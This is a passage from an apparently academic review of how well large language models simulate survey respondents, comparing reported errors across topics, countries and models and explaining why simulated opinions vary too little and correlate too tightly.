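Some of the best results for simulated respondents come from survey experiments. Researchers show different messages to randomly chosen groups, ask everyone the same question and measure the effect as the difference between the groups' average answers. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (*Nature*, 2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 such experiments, all run on nationally representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how people with varied demographic profiles would respond to each message.

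The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study with a slightly different archive. GPT-4's predictions were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts of the same results. In a second archive of 15 very large experiments, each testing many interventions, the correlations were lower but comparable with those of pooled expert forecasts.

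The 70 experiments were pre-registered, but GPT-4 made its predictions after people had answered. A separate analysis checked for memorisation using only studies that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff, and the correlation remained high. This is good evidence against recall, but researchers could still try several prompts against the known results. The check is also harder to repeat with current models. Hewitt told Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, that newer models have been trained on more of the recent studies and can search the web, so researchers may need an archive of studies that have never been online.

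Predicting an effect is a different task from predicting a level of support, because some errors cancel. Suppose that message A produces 40 percent support for a carbon tax and message B produces 44 percent. A model that leans towards environmental policies might predict 60 and 68 percent. Both levels are wrong by at least 20 points, and the model gives the tax a majority that it does not have, but it correctly identifies B as the better message. In general,

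> simulated effect = true effect + (error under B − error under A)

Any lean that is the same under both messages cancels out, leaving only the part of the error that changes with the message, which is 4 points in this example.

Shor and colleagues and Pew found larger errors for Republicans when models predicted levels of opinion. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that predictions in the *Nature* study were more accurate for Republican and White samples. These findings may be compatible, because a model can misjudge where Republicans stand on an issue and still predict which message will change their views.

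The sizes of the predicted effects were much less accurate than their order. According to Bickley, the effects GPT-4 predicted were about twice as large as the real ones. Doubling every prediction leaves a correlation unchanged, so this error can't be detected from the correlation. But researchers who used the predictions to plan an experiment would recruit too few people. The number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so if the real effect is half the predicted one, they need four times as many people as they planned for.

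Halving every prediction would not reliably correct for exaggeration, because the digital twins in Peng and colleagues' hiring study understated people's reaction to algorithms. Bickley reports that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. A ministry with ten draft leaflets could use such a combination to choose three for testing on real people, but it would still need a survey to measure support for the policy.

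## Accuracy from one topic to another

A simulated sample that is accurate on presidential approval may be inaccurate on housing or health care. Peng and colleagues' digital twins matched people on the fairness of hidden fees but overstated support for regulating them. Jang and colleagues' Korean personas were off by 11 points on environmental enforcement and by 39 on work and family. Comparing one study's result on housing with another's on taxes reveals little about the effect of topic, because the studies also differ in model, persona and scoring. Studies that apply one method to several topics give better evidence.

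### Verasight's tests

Verasight published five such tests between August 2025 and June 2026. It sells human surveys, so it has an interest in the outcome, but it publishes the wording of many questions and enough percentages for outsiders to check some of the results.

Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, gave OpenAI models the demographics, party and ideology of 1,500 American adults. The best model, GPT-4o mini, estimated President Trump's approval at 39 percent, compared with 42 percent in the survey. Its average error was about 4 points, while the worst model's was 23.

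Morris then asked about limiting cities' zoning rules so that developers could build more homes, a proposal too recent for the model's training data. Among real people, 28 percent wanted to limit the rules, 43 percent wanted to keep them and 29 percent didn't know. The simulated figures were 59, 41 and 0 percent, so the simulation showed the wrong side ahead. The missing "don't knows" explain only part of the gap, because among people who had an opinion, 39 percent favoured limiting the rules, still 20 points below the simulated figure.

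A month later, Morris, Leff and Enns (2025), in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, used GPT-5 and gave it more information about each person, adding their voting record and opinion of Trump's tariffs. The simulation was off by 11.3 points on whether most undocumented immigrants should get a path to legal status or face deportation. Because the question had only two options, that error shifts the gap between the two sides by nearly 23 points.

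In the same test, the set-up that did best on voting intention for Congress, coming within a point of the survey, did worst of the four on presidential approval, even though party largely determines both answers and pollsters ask both questions constantly. This is a problem for anyone hoping to tune a simulation on one question and use it on another.

When Morris and Leff (2025) asked about coffee instead of politics in *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research*, the average error rose to 19.8 points. In the simulation, 91 percent of Americans drank coffee daily, compared with 56 percent in the survey. Adding people's coffee habits to the persona cut the error from 20 points to 9 on a question about Starbucks' prices, and from 18 to 11 on a choice between new drinks.

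*Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) reports the widest test. Morris and Leff invited other researchers to submit questions, which made it harder for Verasight to choose ones that suited its case. They put 52 single-answer questions to 2,000 adults and to GPT-5.2, and the average error was 14.5 points. Of the six categories, politics had the lowest average error (12.1 points) and health care the highest (23.4), with life, education, technology and society in between. These figures leave out questions that allowed several answers, which Morris and Leff dropped because the simulation did so badly on them. The model never chose 24 of the 77 options on those questions.

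The category averages do not show how much the error varied from question to question. It was 2.5 points on restricting Black Lives Matter protests and 3.4 on whether capitalism works for the average American, but 29 on whether workers who understand AI are less likely to lose their jobs and 33 on whether employers respect online degrees as much as traditional ones.

The health care figure is also easy to misread because some questions in that category were about personal experience rather than policy. One was about how often people had found it easy to get the care they needed. In Verasight's detailed results, 43 percent of people said "always", but no simulated respondent did. The model seems to have based its answers on income. None of its respondents earning under $50,000 said "always" or "usually", compared with 96 percent of those earning over $150,000. Among real people, the figures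 were 73 and 84 percent.

### Sixteen political questions

In June 2026, Verasight reported on the strongest simulation it could build. It took 1,000 people's demographics from census records and used about 15,000 earlier interviews to predict each person's party, ideology and 2024 vote. GPT-5.4 then gave a probability for every answer. Because the political details are predicted, these "digital twins", as Verasight calls them, are closer to ordinary persona prompts.

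The average error over 16 questions was 6.6 points. The largest error, 12.8 points, was on a question about how much people had heard about an American military strike in Venezuela. It is a poor example of failure on policy attitudes, because the question was about awareness of an event, and the strike took place after the model's training data ended.

Seven of the questions were about policies. They are hard to compare by average error alone, because questions with more options tend to have smaller average errors. A fairer figure is the total variation distance, which is the share of simulated respondents who would have to change their answer for the percentages to match:

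> share misplaced = (number of options / 2) × average error

The last column of the table applies this formula to Verasight's published errors, assuming that they cover every option.

| Question | Options | Average error (points) | Share misplaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax cuts or social spending | 4 | 11.0 | 22 |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 3 | 9.2 | 14 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 3 | 8.8 | 13 |
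| Government health insurance for all | 5 | 6.5 | 16 |
| Higher taxes on companies and high earners | 6 | 6.1 | 18 |
| New tariffs | 5 | 5.3 | 13 |
| Easier immigration for skilled workers | 5 | 4.1 | 10 |
| Approval of President Trump | 3 | 2.1 | 3 |
| Vote for Congress | 3 | 1.8 | 3 |

The average error on the seven policies was 7.3 points, more than three times the error on approval. When error is measured by share misplaced, the policies were about five times worse than approval, and the tax increase moved from fifth place to second. Someone who had checked the system only against approval and voting intention would have expected far better results on policy.

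Adding current news to the prompts to help with new topics made most answers less accurate. The model responded to the news as if it were an instruction, and the simulated respondents' answers moved towards the national opinion the news implied.

### Immigration, ethics and everyday life

Lam and colleagues compared two subjects within the World Values Survey, using personas of Singaporeans that did not include party or ideology. GPT-5.4 responded to eight statements about immigration and, for ethics, judged whether 19 acts, such as tax evasion, divorce and euthanasia, could be justified. When it answered one block of questions at a time, its averages were off from the human averages by 0.60 human standard deviations on immigration and 0.31 on ethics. When it answered all the questions at once, the errors were 0.47 and 0.33. The error on immigration was about twice the error on ethics under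 the first procedure and about 1.4 times under the second.

With one block at a time, the simulation was more favourable to immigration than people were on all eight statements. The gap was largest for the statement that immigration gives asylum to political refugees, where people averaged 0.52 and the simulation 1.76 on a scale from 0 (disagree) to 2 (agree). Some of the statements can be read as plain facts, which may explain why nearly every simulated respondent agreed that immigration fills important job vacancies. The immigration questions had three answer options and the ethical questions had ten, so the two topics differed in format as well as subject.

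A Dutch study, *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), covers more of daily life. It used a panel of people surveyed year after year. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 predicted the answers that samples of 500 panel members gave from 2023 onwards. Some prompts contained only 34 background facts about the person, while others added either a summary of the person's earlier answers or the earlier answers most relevant to the new question.

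The simulated percentages were closest to the human ones on family and household, politics and values, and religion and ethnicity. They were furthest off on personality and on social integration and leisure. On the panel's regular questionnaires, GPT-5.4 got 48 percent of individual answers right when given no personal information. The three models got 49 to 52 percent right when given background facts and at most 54 percent when given earlier answers.

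Jia and colleagues then trained statistical models to predict which of about 133,000 simulated answers were right. The best predictor was how much people's answers to the question varied, followed by the number of options. Simulated answers were most often right when people largely agreed and the question had few options.

Nobody knows how much answers will vary before running the survey, so the researchers also tested predictions without that information. Using the subject, the question format and the person's background, the best statistical model correctly classified 70.5 percent of the simulated answers as right or wrong. Accuracy was 75.7 percent when the data also included how people had answered, while labelling every answer as right would have given roughly 53 percent. A pollster could therefore anticipate some of the failures, but would still miss many.

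### Facial recognition

*Evaluating Silicon Sampling* (Ma, 2025) tested language models on a question from technology policy. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, all now superseded, predicted whether each of 6,076 survey respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States accepted facial recognition.

When the personas contained only demographics, the simulated answers differed from people's real ones by an average of 0.90 to 1.73 points on a five-point scale, which corresponds to an individual-level accuracy of 0.57 to 0.78. Agreement beyond chance was close to zero. The error varied by question even within this one subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers were off by 0.93 points on facial recognition in general and by 1.73 on its use in the private sphere.

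The prompts may have made the task harder than necessary. Ma's example prompt includes age, gender, income, education, minority status and type of area, but not country. If the other prompts used the same format, the models could not distinguish a Chinese respondent from a German one. Ma does not report results by country.

When the personas also included people's experience of facial recognition and their opinion of its usefulness and reliability, agreement rose to between 0.37 and 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But someone who considers facial recognition useful and reliable will usually accept it, so including these details comes close to telling the model the answer.

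### The same questions in other countries

In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on the same World Values Survey questions in ten countries. Demographic personas were fairly accurate for the United Kingdom and significantly less accurate for countries such as Ghana that are less common in training data.

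When the researchers told one model, Gemma 4, to answer as a typical human, its answers resembled those of Catholic European countries. Naming a country moved the answers towards that country's values, but not far enough. Personas built from people's own stated values narrowed the gap between countries, but writing them requires a local survey. The researchers chose nine of the ten countries for their extreme values, so the differences between more typical countries may be smaller.

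A model that is accurate on a topic in the United States therefore can't be assumed to be accurate abroad, even with identical wording. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested four models on ten questions from the US General Social Survey and on 16 World Values Survey questions in 63 countries. To judge how much of a drop in accuracy was due to the model, they also scored a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with similar demographics.

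| | Best language model | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| US social attitudes, answers right (%) | 59 | 59 |
| Values in 63 countries, answers right (%) | 28 | 39 |

The best model's score fell by 31 points between the two surveys, and the lookup table's fell by 20. About two-thirds of the model's drop therefore came from questions that were harder for any method, partly because many of them used longer scales. The rest is specific to the language models. The American personas also included party and political views, which the international ones lacked.

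The gap between topics also depends on whether the researcher asks for single answers or probabilities. Chen and colleagues measured the distance between simulated and human percentages on a scale from 0 to 1. When the models gave single answers, the distance was 0.06 to 0.09 for the American questions and 0.23 to 0.38 for the international ones. When they gave probabilities, it fell to about 0.02 or less for the American questions and, for the models that produced usable output, 0.04 to 0.05 for the international ones.

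### Why some topics go better than others

Verasight explains its results partly by how often pollsters ask a question and partly by how closely the answers follow party lines. The two usually go together, as with presidential approval, but not for a few unusual questions. Morris and Leff asked whether people would visit a hypothetical "Trump Land" theme park. Few if any pollsters had probably asked this before, yet the error was only 3.8 points. In the June test, the error was 4.6 points on whether a recent military operation in Iran was a good use of taxpayers' money. The error was 9.2 points on deportation, which recent polls have often asked about. These few questions suggest that accuracy depends more on how closely answers follow party lines than on how often pollsters ask the question.

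However, models can be inaccurate even on topics that divide people along party lines, such as fee regulation and Taiwan's relationship with China. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, gave three open models people's answers to 28 questions from a 2024 election survey and had them predict the same people's answers to 14 others. The models were right 67 percent of the time on which party would best improve welfare, but only 23 percent on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China. Ku and colleagues attribute the differences in accuracy between topics largely to party.

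But the three topics with the lowest accuracy all used scales from 0 to 10, on which a random guess is right 9 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent on a five-option question. One of the three was how much people liked the Democratic Progressive Party, a highly partisan question on which the models were right only 30 percent of the time.

The long scale can't fully explain the result on independence, because a statistical model trained on other respondents got 56 percent right. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training made the language models hedge. But hedging towards the middle would have made their answers vary less than people's, and two of the three models gave answers that varied more.

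A broader explanation that fits more of the evidence is that simulations do better when the persona contains something closely related to the answer. In American politics that is usually party, for coffee it is drinking habits, and for facial recognition it is whether the person finds the technology useful. This may also explain why Bafna and colleagues, whose personas included earlier answers on similar subjects, had more success with behaviour and experience than with attitudes, while Verasight found experience especially hard to predict. But related details do not always help. On the tariff question, the fullest set-up made estimates of approval less accurate.

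Simulations do best on questions where people agree, partly because always giving the most popular answer works well on those questions. In Verasight's January test, every simulated respondent said that an undergraduate degree was "somewhat important" in the job market. Only 43 percent of people did, so 57 percent of the simulated answers were misplaced. If 90 percent of people had given that answer, only 10 percent of the simulated answers would have been misplaced.

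The choice of measure can reverse this finding. In Singapore, every simulated respondent said that seven of the acts, including theft and bribery, were never justifiable, and most people's answers were close to that. The average error was 0.56 points on the ten-point scale for these seven acts and 0.70 for the other twelve. In standard deviations, the error was larger for the seven acts (0.38) than for the other twelve (0.28), because people's answers to the seven varied less and the error was divided by that smaller spread.

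Stable opinions are a plausible explanation for the Dutch results, but Jia and colleagues inferred this from the kinds of topics with accurate predictions. A persona's background facts also directly reveal information about family and religion, which could explain the accuracy on those topics. A direct test would compare the error on each question with how often people give the same answer when asked again.

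Social desirability could explain why the simulated Singaporeans all condemned theft and bribery. It is a weaker explanation for why they were also more accepting of divorce and homosexuality than real Singaporeans. Their greater acceptance seems to reflect the liberal slant of the model's training more than an effort to give the locally respectable answer. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) takes a more direct approach, labelling each answer to ten American election-survey questions, including one on gun regulation, by how socially desirable it is.

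Researchers have isolated only one of these explanations, the contents of the persona, by changing its details while keeping the people, questions and model the same. Evidence for the others depends on whichever questions a survey happened to include. Separating them would require questions in a single format that vary party alignment, familiarity and agreement independently.

### Errors by topic

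The table gives the main results, with ranges where a study used several models or procedures.

| Topic | Study | Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential approval, US | Verasight | GPT-5.4 | Average topline error | 2.1 points |
| Vote for Congress, US | Verasight | GPT-5.4 | Average topline error | 1.8 points |
| Seven policies, US | Verasight | GPT-5.4 | Average topline error | 7.3 points |
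| Housing and zoning, US | Morris | GPT-4o mini | Average topline error | 21 points |
| Legal status or deportation, US | Morris and colleagues | GPT-5 | Average topline error | 11.3 points |
| Coffee, US | Morris and Leff | GPT-5 | Average topline error | 19.8 points |
| Politics, US | Morris and Leff | GPT-5.2 | Average topline error | 12.1 points |
| Health care, US | Morris and Leff | GPT-5.2 | Average topline error | 23.4 points |
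| Immigration, Singapore | Lam and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Difference in means | 0.47 to 0.60 SD |
| Ethics, Singapore | Lam and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Difference in means | 0.31 to 0.33 SD |
| Facial recognition, four countries | Ma | Three models | Average individual error, five-point scale | 0.90 to 1.73 |
| Social attitudes, US | Chen and colleagues | Four models | Individual answers right | 50 to 59% |
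| Values, 63 countries | Chen and colleagues | Four models | Individual answers right | 17 to 28% |
| Best party for welfare, Taiwan | Ku and colleagues | Three models | Individual answers right | 67% |
| Independence or unification, Taiwan | Ku and colleagues | Three models | Individual answers right | 23% |
| Regular questionnaires, Netherlands | Jia and colleagues | Three models | Individual answers right | 49 to 54% |

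Points, standard deviations and percentages of correct answers cannot be converted into one another without the original data, so these results don't show whether simulations were more accurate on Singaporean immigration or American health care. Comparing rows with the same measure can also mislead. The percentage of correct answers depends on the number of options, and the Taiwanese and some of the Dutch personas included earlier answers that the others lacked. The two American political averages, 12.1 and 7.3 points, come from different questions, models and ways of asking, so the lower figure doesn't show that simulations improved between January and June. The safest comparisons are between questions in the same test with the same number of options, such as approval and deportation in Verasight's June study, where the errors were 2.1 and 9.2 points.

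## Spread of opinion, group differences and the links between attitudes

The comparisons by topic scored each question separately, but policy research usually needs more than that. For example, a government planning a carbon tax wants to know who opposes it, how strongly, and whether the same people also oppose a higher minimum wage, since combining the two policies might win some of them over.

### When both toplines are right and the link is wrong

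Suppose 50 of every 100 people support a carbon tax and 50 support a higher minimum wage. The table shows an invented public and two invented simulations.

| Number of people out of 100 | Public | Simulation A | Simulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support both | 30 | 48 | 25 |
| Support only the carbon tax | 20 | 2 | 25 |
| Support only the minimum wage | 20 | 2 | 25 |
| Support neither | 30 | 48 | 25 |
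| Correlation between the answers | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0 |

The overall result on both questions is 50 percent in every column. But Simulation A has only 4 people with mixed views, compared with 40 in the public, and these are the people a compromise might persuade. In Simulation B, the two answers are unrelated.

A correlation matrix covers every pair of questions in a questionnaire. It is a table with one row and one column for each question, and each cell gives the correlation between the answers to two of them. A survey with 52 questions has 1,326 different pairs.

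### Belief systems that are too tidy

Political scientists use "constraint" to mean how closely a person's views are tied together. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) recounts Converse's 1964 argument that most people's political views are only weakly constrained and that tight belief systems are concentrated among the politically engaged.

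Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 language models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. They used polychoric correlations, which treat each answer on an ordered scale as a rough measure of an underlying continuous attitude, and measured constraint in two ways. The first is the share of all variation that a single dimension can account for. For two questions with correlation r, this share is (1 + r)/2, or 0.60 for the invented public and 0.96 for Simulation A. The second is based on the determinant of the correlation matrix, which is 1 when no answers are correlated and 0 when at least one answer can be calculated exactly from the others. For two questions, the determinant is 1 − r², or 0.96 for the public and 0.15 for Simulation A.

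Across the models, the simulated respondents showed substantially higher constraint than the public, meaning that their attitudes on different issues were more tightly linked. The leading dimension explained too much of the variation in their answers, and secondary patterns were missing. An analyst looking for people who support welfare spending but oppose immigration, for example, could therefore miss them. When Barrie and Cerina statistically held the personas' traits constant, constraint fell far more among the models than among people. The traits in the prompt therefore account for much of the link between simulated answers, whereas people's views are also linked by many things that demographics do not capture.

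*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini to simulate 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed 31 facts. Ten covered country, demographics and circumstances, and the other 21 were the person's own ratings of values such as equal treatment or tradition. These personas were therefore richer than purely demographic ones, although they did not include political party. The models answered 15 questions on subjects such as immigration, income redistribution, climate change and trust.

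To count how many independent patterns the answers contained, the researchers used the participation ratio:

> participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ measures the variation along one independent pattern in the correlation matrix. The ratio would be 15 if answers to the 15 questions were uncorrelated and 1 if they were perfectly correlated. It was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. Each question went to the model in a separate request, so the models could not have matched their answers to earlier ones.

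One could object that the human figures understate how organised people's views really are. People misread questions or answer differently on another day, and such random error weakens correlations:

> observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of question 1 × reliability of question 2)

If two measures each have a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.5 between them appears as 0.35. A simulation without this measurement error could be closer to people's underlying attitudes than the survey is. But *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* reports that models exaggerated the correlations between psychological scales even after a correction for measurement error. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends counting it as a failure when simulated data have a cleaner structure than human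 data. It cites Choi and colleagues, whose simulated respondents showed a stronger correlation between believing misinformation and intending to share it than real people do. An anti-misinformation campaign based on that result would put too much effort into changing beliefs.

According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Ma and Powell found that models predict the associations between pairs of attitudes fairly well at the aggregate level, while Williams and colleagues found that neither persona prompts nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey. Both results can be true, because a model may correctly predict which attitudes go together but overstate how strongly they are correlated. Simulation A gets the direction of the link right.

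### Matching whole respondents

Correlations describe pairs of questions, but a respondent is a combination of answers to all of them. Kumagae and Kaneko therefore treat each person's answers to 100 questions as a point, and define the distance between two people as the average difference between their answers. For every real person, they find the nearest simulated respondent. They then calculate

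> respondent coverage gap = D(person to nearest simulated respondent) / D(person to nearest other person)

where D is the 95th percentile of the distances. The measure therefore concentrates on people who are hard to match but leaves out the most extreme 5 percent. A value of 1 means that the simulation covers the public as well as a second sample of real people would. The researchers compared people and simulated respondents who shared the same demographic attributes, using American data from the World Values Survey and the 2024 American National Election Studies.

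| Source of the comparison respondents | World Values Survey | Election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Other real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model with pairwise correlations | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn independently | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| Six language models, percentages corrected | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |

In the main tests, all six language models did worse than a program that draws each answer independently, so that its answers are linked only through shared demographics. Both statistical methods had the advantage of using the human answers. When the researchers corrected the language models' percentages on each question, every model did better than independent drawing. The models' combinations of answers therefore contain some information about which views go together, but in the main tests the errors in their percentages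 outweighed it.

The models failed in two ways. Respondents simulated by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemma 4 and Llama 3.3 stayed close to some real people but clustered around typical ones and left unusual people unmatched. On the election survey, GPT-5.4-nano, Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real person. Simulating more respondents improved the match only slowly. On part of the World Values Survey data, the three models tested with 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 people still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13, while independent drawing had reached 1.00.

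### How low spread and exaggerated differences arise together

The digital twins in Peng and colleagues' studies usually varied less than people, yet Pew and Shor and colleagues found simulated groups too far apart. These findings seem to conflict, but both follow if a model makes the people within each group too much alike. The variation in a survey question has two parts:

> total variance = variance within groups + variance between groups

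With two groups of equal size, the variance between them is the square of half the gap between their averages. In the invented example below, Democrats and Republicans rate a new regulation from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support).

| | Public | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats answering 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (%) | 10, 15, 20, 35, 20 | 0, 0, 10, 80, 10 |
| Republicans answering 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (%) | 20, 35, 20, 15, 10 | 10, 80, 10, 0, 0 |
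| Overall average | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Gap between the parties' averages | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Variance within parties | 1.54 | 0.20 |
| Variance between parties | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Overall standard deviation | 1.30 | 1.10 |

The simulation gives most members of each party that party's most common answer, so the Democrats who oppose the regulation and the Republicans who support it disappear. In the real public, these people bring the two party averages closer together. Without them, the gap grows from 0.8 to 2.0 points. The overall spread still falls, because the variance within the parties drops by 1.34 while the variance between them rises by only 0.84.

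The same process can create the tidy belief systems. Suppose a second question has the same percentages, and the answers to the two questions are unrelated within each party. The correlation between them then equals the between-party share of the total variance, which is 0.09 for the public and 0.83 for the simulation. Holding party constant would eliminate the simulated link. Barrie and Cerina similarly found that holding personas' traits constant greatly reduced constraint.

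Suchecki and Florès measured both parts of the variance in real data, using the persona's 31 facts in place of party. The figures are averages over the 15 questions, scaled so that the total variance of people's answers is 1.

| Part of the variance | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not explained by the persona | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
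| Total | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

Differences between personas were two to three times too large, while differences among people with similar personas had mostly disappeared. Random error in people's answers accounts for some of the unexplained human variance, but it would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variation in a typical human answer to explain the whole contrast with GPT-5-mini.

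The balance between the two parts differs from question to question. On whether obedience is the most important value for children to learn, the persona alone produced more variance in the simulated answers than people showed in total. GPT-5-mini made 89 percent of its respondents "quite interested" in politics, compared with 33 percent of people, which left little room for differences of any kind. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) found an extreme case in Chinese data, where the older model Qwen2.5 gave the same response to at least 96 percent of the questions when a prompt specified a low income and no college degree, whatever else the prompt contained.

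The variance of answers to a yes-or-no question depends only on the overall share who say yes, so it can't show whether a model's answers have lost variety. If half the public supports a rule, the variance is the same whether support is 55% in one party and 45% in the other, or 100% and 0%, so the error appears only in the results for each party.

### Two meanings of an exaggerated difference

A simulated group difference can look exaggerated even when it is smaller than the real one. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) had open models choose between the same pairs of policy proposals as adults in Chile, France and Brazil. They used the choices to place real and simulated people on a map of political preferences. In the main comparisons, the simulated people's positions had only 0.4 to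 10.5 percent of the human variance.

Qwen3-32B, one of the models in the Chilean test, reproduced 59 percent of the human distance between left and right but only 6.2 percent of the variance, so its standard deviation was about a quarter of the human one. When each distance is divided by the standard deviation of its own sample, the simulated distance is about 2.4 times as large as the human one. A researcher who standardised the simulated distance by the simulated standard deviation would therefore report a far more divided country than one who used the human standard deviation.

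*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), a psychometric audit, shows why the choice of scale matters. It used 263 Lithuanian employees' answers to 68 questions about their performance, engagement and attitudes to change at work. Thirty-seven models answered as 100 of these employees, then again after the researchers changed one fact in each profile. The table gives the average size of the effect of this change in human standard deviations.

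| Fact changed | Shift in simulated answers | Difference among people |
|---|---|---|
| Manager or not | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| University or secondary education | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Woman or man | 0.06 | None detected |

On average, the models did not exaggerate differences between groups, but they added a small gender effect that the human data do not support. The education comparison is weak because only 15 people in the sample had no more than secondary education. The paper's abstract presents large, stereotyped education effects as a main finding, but the figures in the abstract do not match the detailed results.

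When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė instead divided each shift by how much it varied between simulated respondents, the effect of being a manager rose from 0.49 to 1.07. A model that moves everyone by nearly the same amount scores high on this measure even if the movement is small.

The simulated answers were still too strongly correlated with one another. By a common threshold, 67 percent of the pairs of subscales were too similar to count as measuring different things, compared with 33 percent among the employees. A simulation can therefore get the average differences between groups about right and still misrepresent how attitudes are related. The audit suggests that exaggeration depends on the trait and the topic. It does not contradict the exaggerated party gaps in American studies, because management rank is not a political identity and these profiles did not include party.

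### A persona that determines too much

Suchecki and Florès attribute the pattern to "over-determination", meaning that the persona determines the simulated answer far more than it does the real person's. The models' answers depended heavily on whichever persona fact was closest in meaning to the question. For income redistribution, the person's rating of equal treatment accounted for 67 percent of the persona-explained variance in GPT-5-mini's answers, but only 14 percent in people's answers, for which country mattered most.

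To test this, the researchers withheld the three facts that had most influenced GPT-5-mini's answers to each question and had it answer again as 1,000 of the personas. The share of variance explained by the persona fell from 0.43 to 0.23. It fell about as much when the prompt kept the three headings and marked them "not recorded", so the shorter prompt did not cause the drop.

Withholding some of the facts did not restore the variety seen among people. The average share of the most common answer rose from 45 to 55 percent, and the model relied more on the remaining facts. Asking the same persona repeatedly also added little variety, since the variation between its answers was only 12 percent of the variance that the persona leaves unexplained among people.

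The experiment is good evidence that a few details in the prompt drive the answers, at least for this model. It does not explain why those details affect the answers so much, but part of the reason may be that the prompt always placed the values just before the question. In American personas, party probably has a role like the one equal treatment had here, although the experiment did not test that.

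### The way of asking

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia gave Qwen3-32B each person's position on a numbered left-right scale, first without labels and then with the ends marked "extreme left" and "extreme right". The labels changed 20 to 28 percent of its choices. In Chile, the correlation between the human and simulated left-right divides over the proposals was −0.44 without labels, meaning the model had the divide largely backwards, and 0.41 with them. The spread of opinion remained far too low in all three countries, and in Chile it fell further even though the simulated divide had moved closer to the human one.

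A larger change is to ask models for a whole group's percentages instead of simulating individuals. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) also found this generally more accurate, but the models then underestimated how alike members of an ideological group are, especially liberals. The lack of variety within simulated groups therefore comes partly from simulating individuals, since the models can describe more disagreement than their simulated respondents show.

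### Post-training and the training text

The evidence on training is less direct. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, argue that models learn to give a group's most common answer because training rewards correct predictions. If a share pᵢ of the group holds view i, and the model gives that view with probability qᵢ, then

> chance of matching a random member = Σ pᵢqᵢ

A model matches individual respondents' answers most often when it always gives the most common answer in their group. In a group split 60 to 40, this is right 60 percent of the time, while giving each answer in proportion to its share of the group is right only 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

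The argument fits post-training better than the first stage of training. The first stage scores a model on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The average score, Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, is highest when the model's probability for each word, qᵢ, equals that word's true probability, pᵢ, so a model trained only in this way should learn the 60 to 40 split. Post-training can instead reward whichever reply raters prefer, which may favour a single safe or typical answer.

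*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* supports a role for post-training. Large models trained to follow instructions had an internal structure that matched the relationships between psychological scales, while models without that training did not. Models with a stronger structure tended to exaggerate the correlations in their answers more (a correlation of 0.68 across models). However, the study compared existing models, whose training may differ in other ways. Suchecki and Florès cite evidence from Kirk and colleagues that training on human feedback reduces the variety of a model's output, but caution that this does not establish the cause in the two models they tested. A direct test would give one model the same survey before and after each stage of post-training.

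Stereotyped text is also only an inferred cause. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* notes that a model can pick up associations from outsiders' descriptions of a group, which may differ from what the group's members think. If Converse was right about the politically engaged, training on text written by political enthusiasts could also lead a model to link views more closely than most people do. Testing either idea would require changing the training text and retraining the model, which none of these studies did.

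### What a model knows about groups and what it uses

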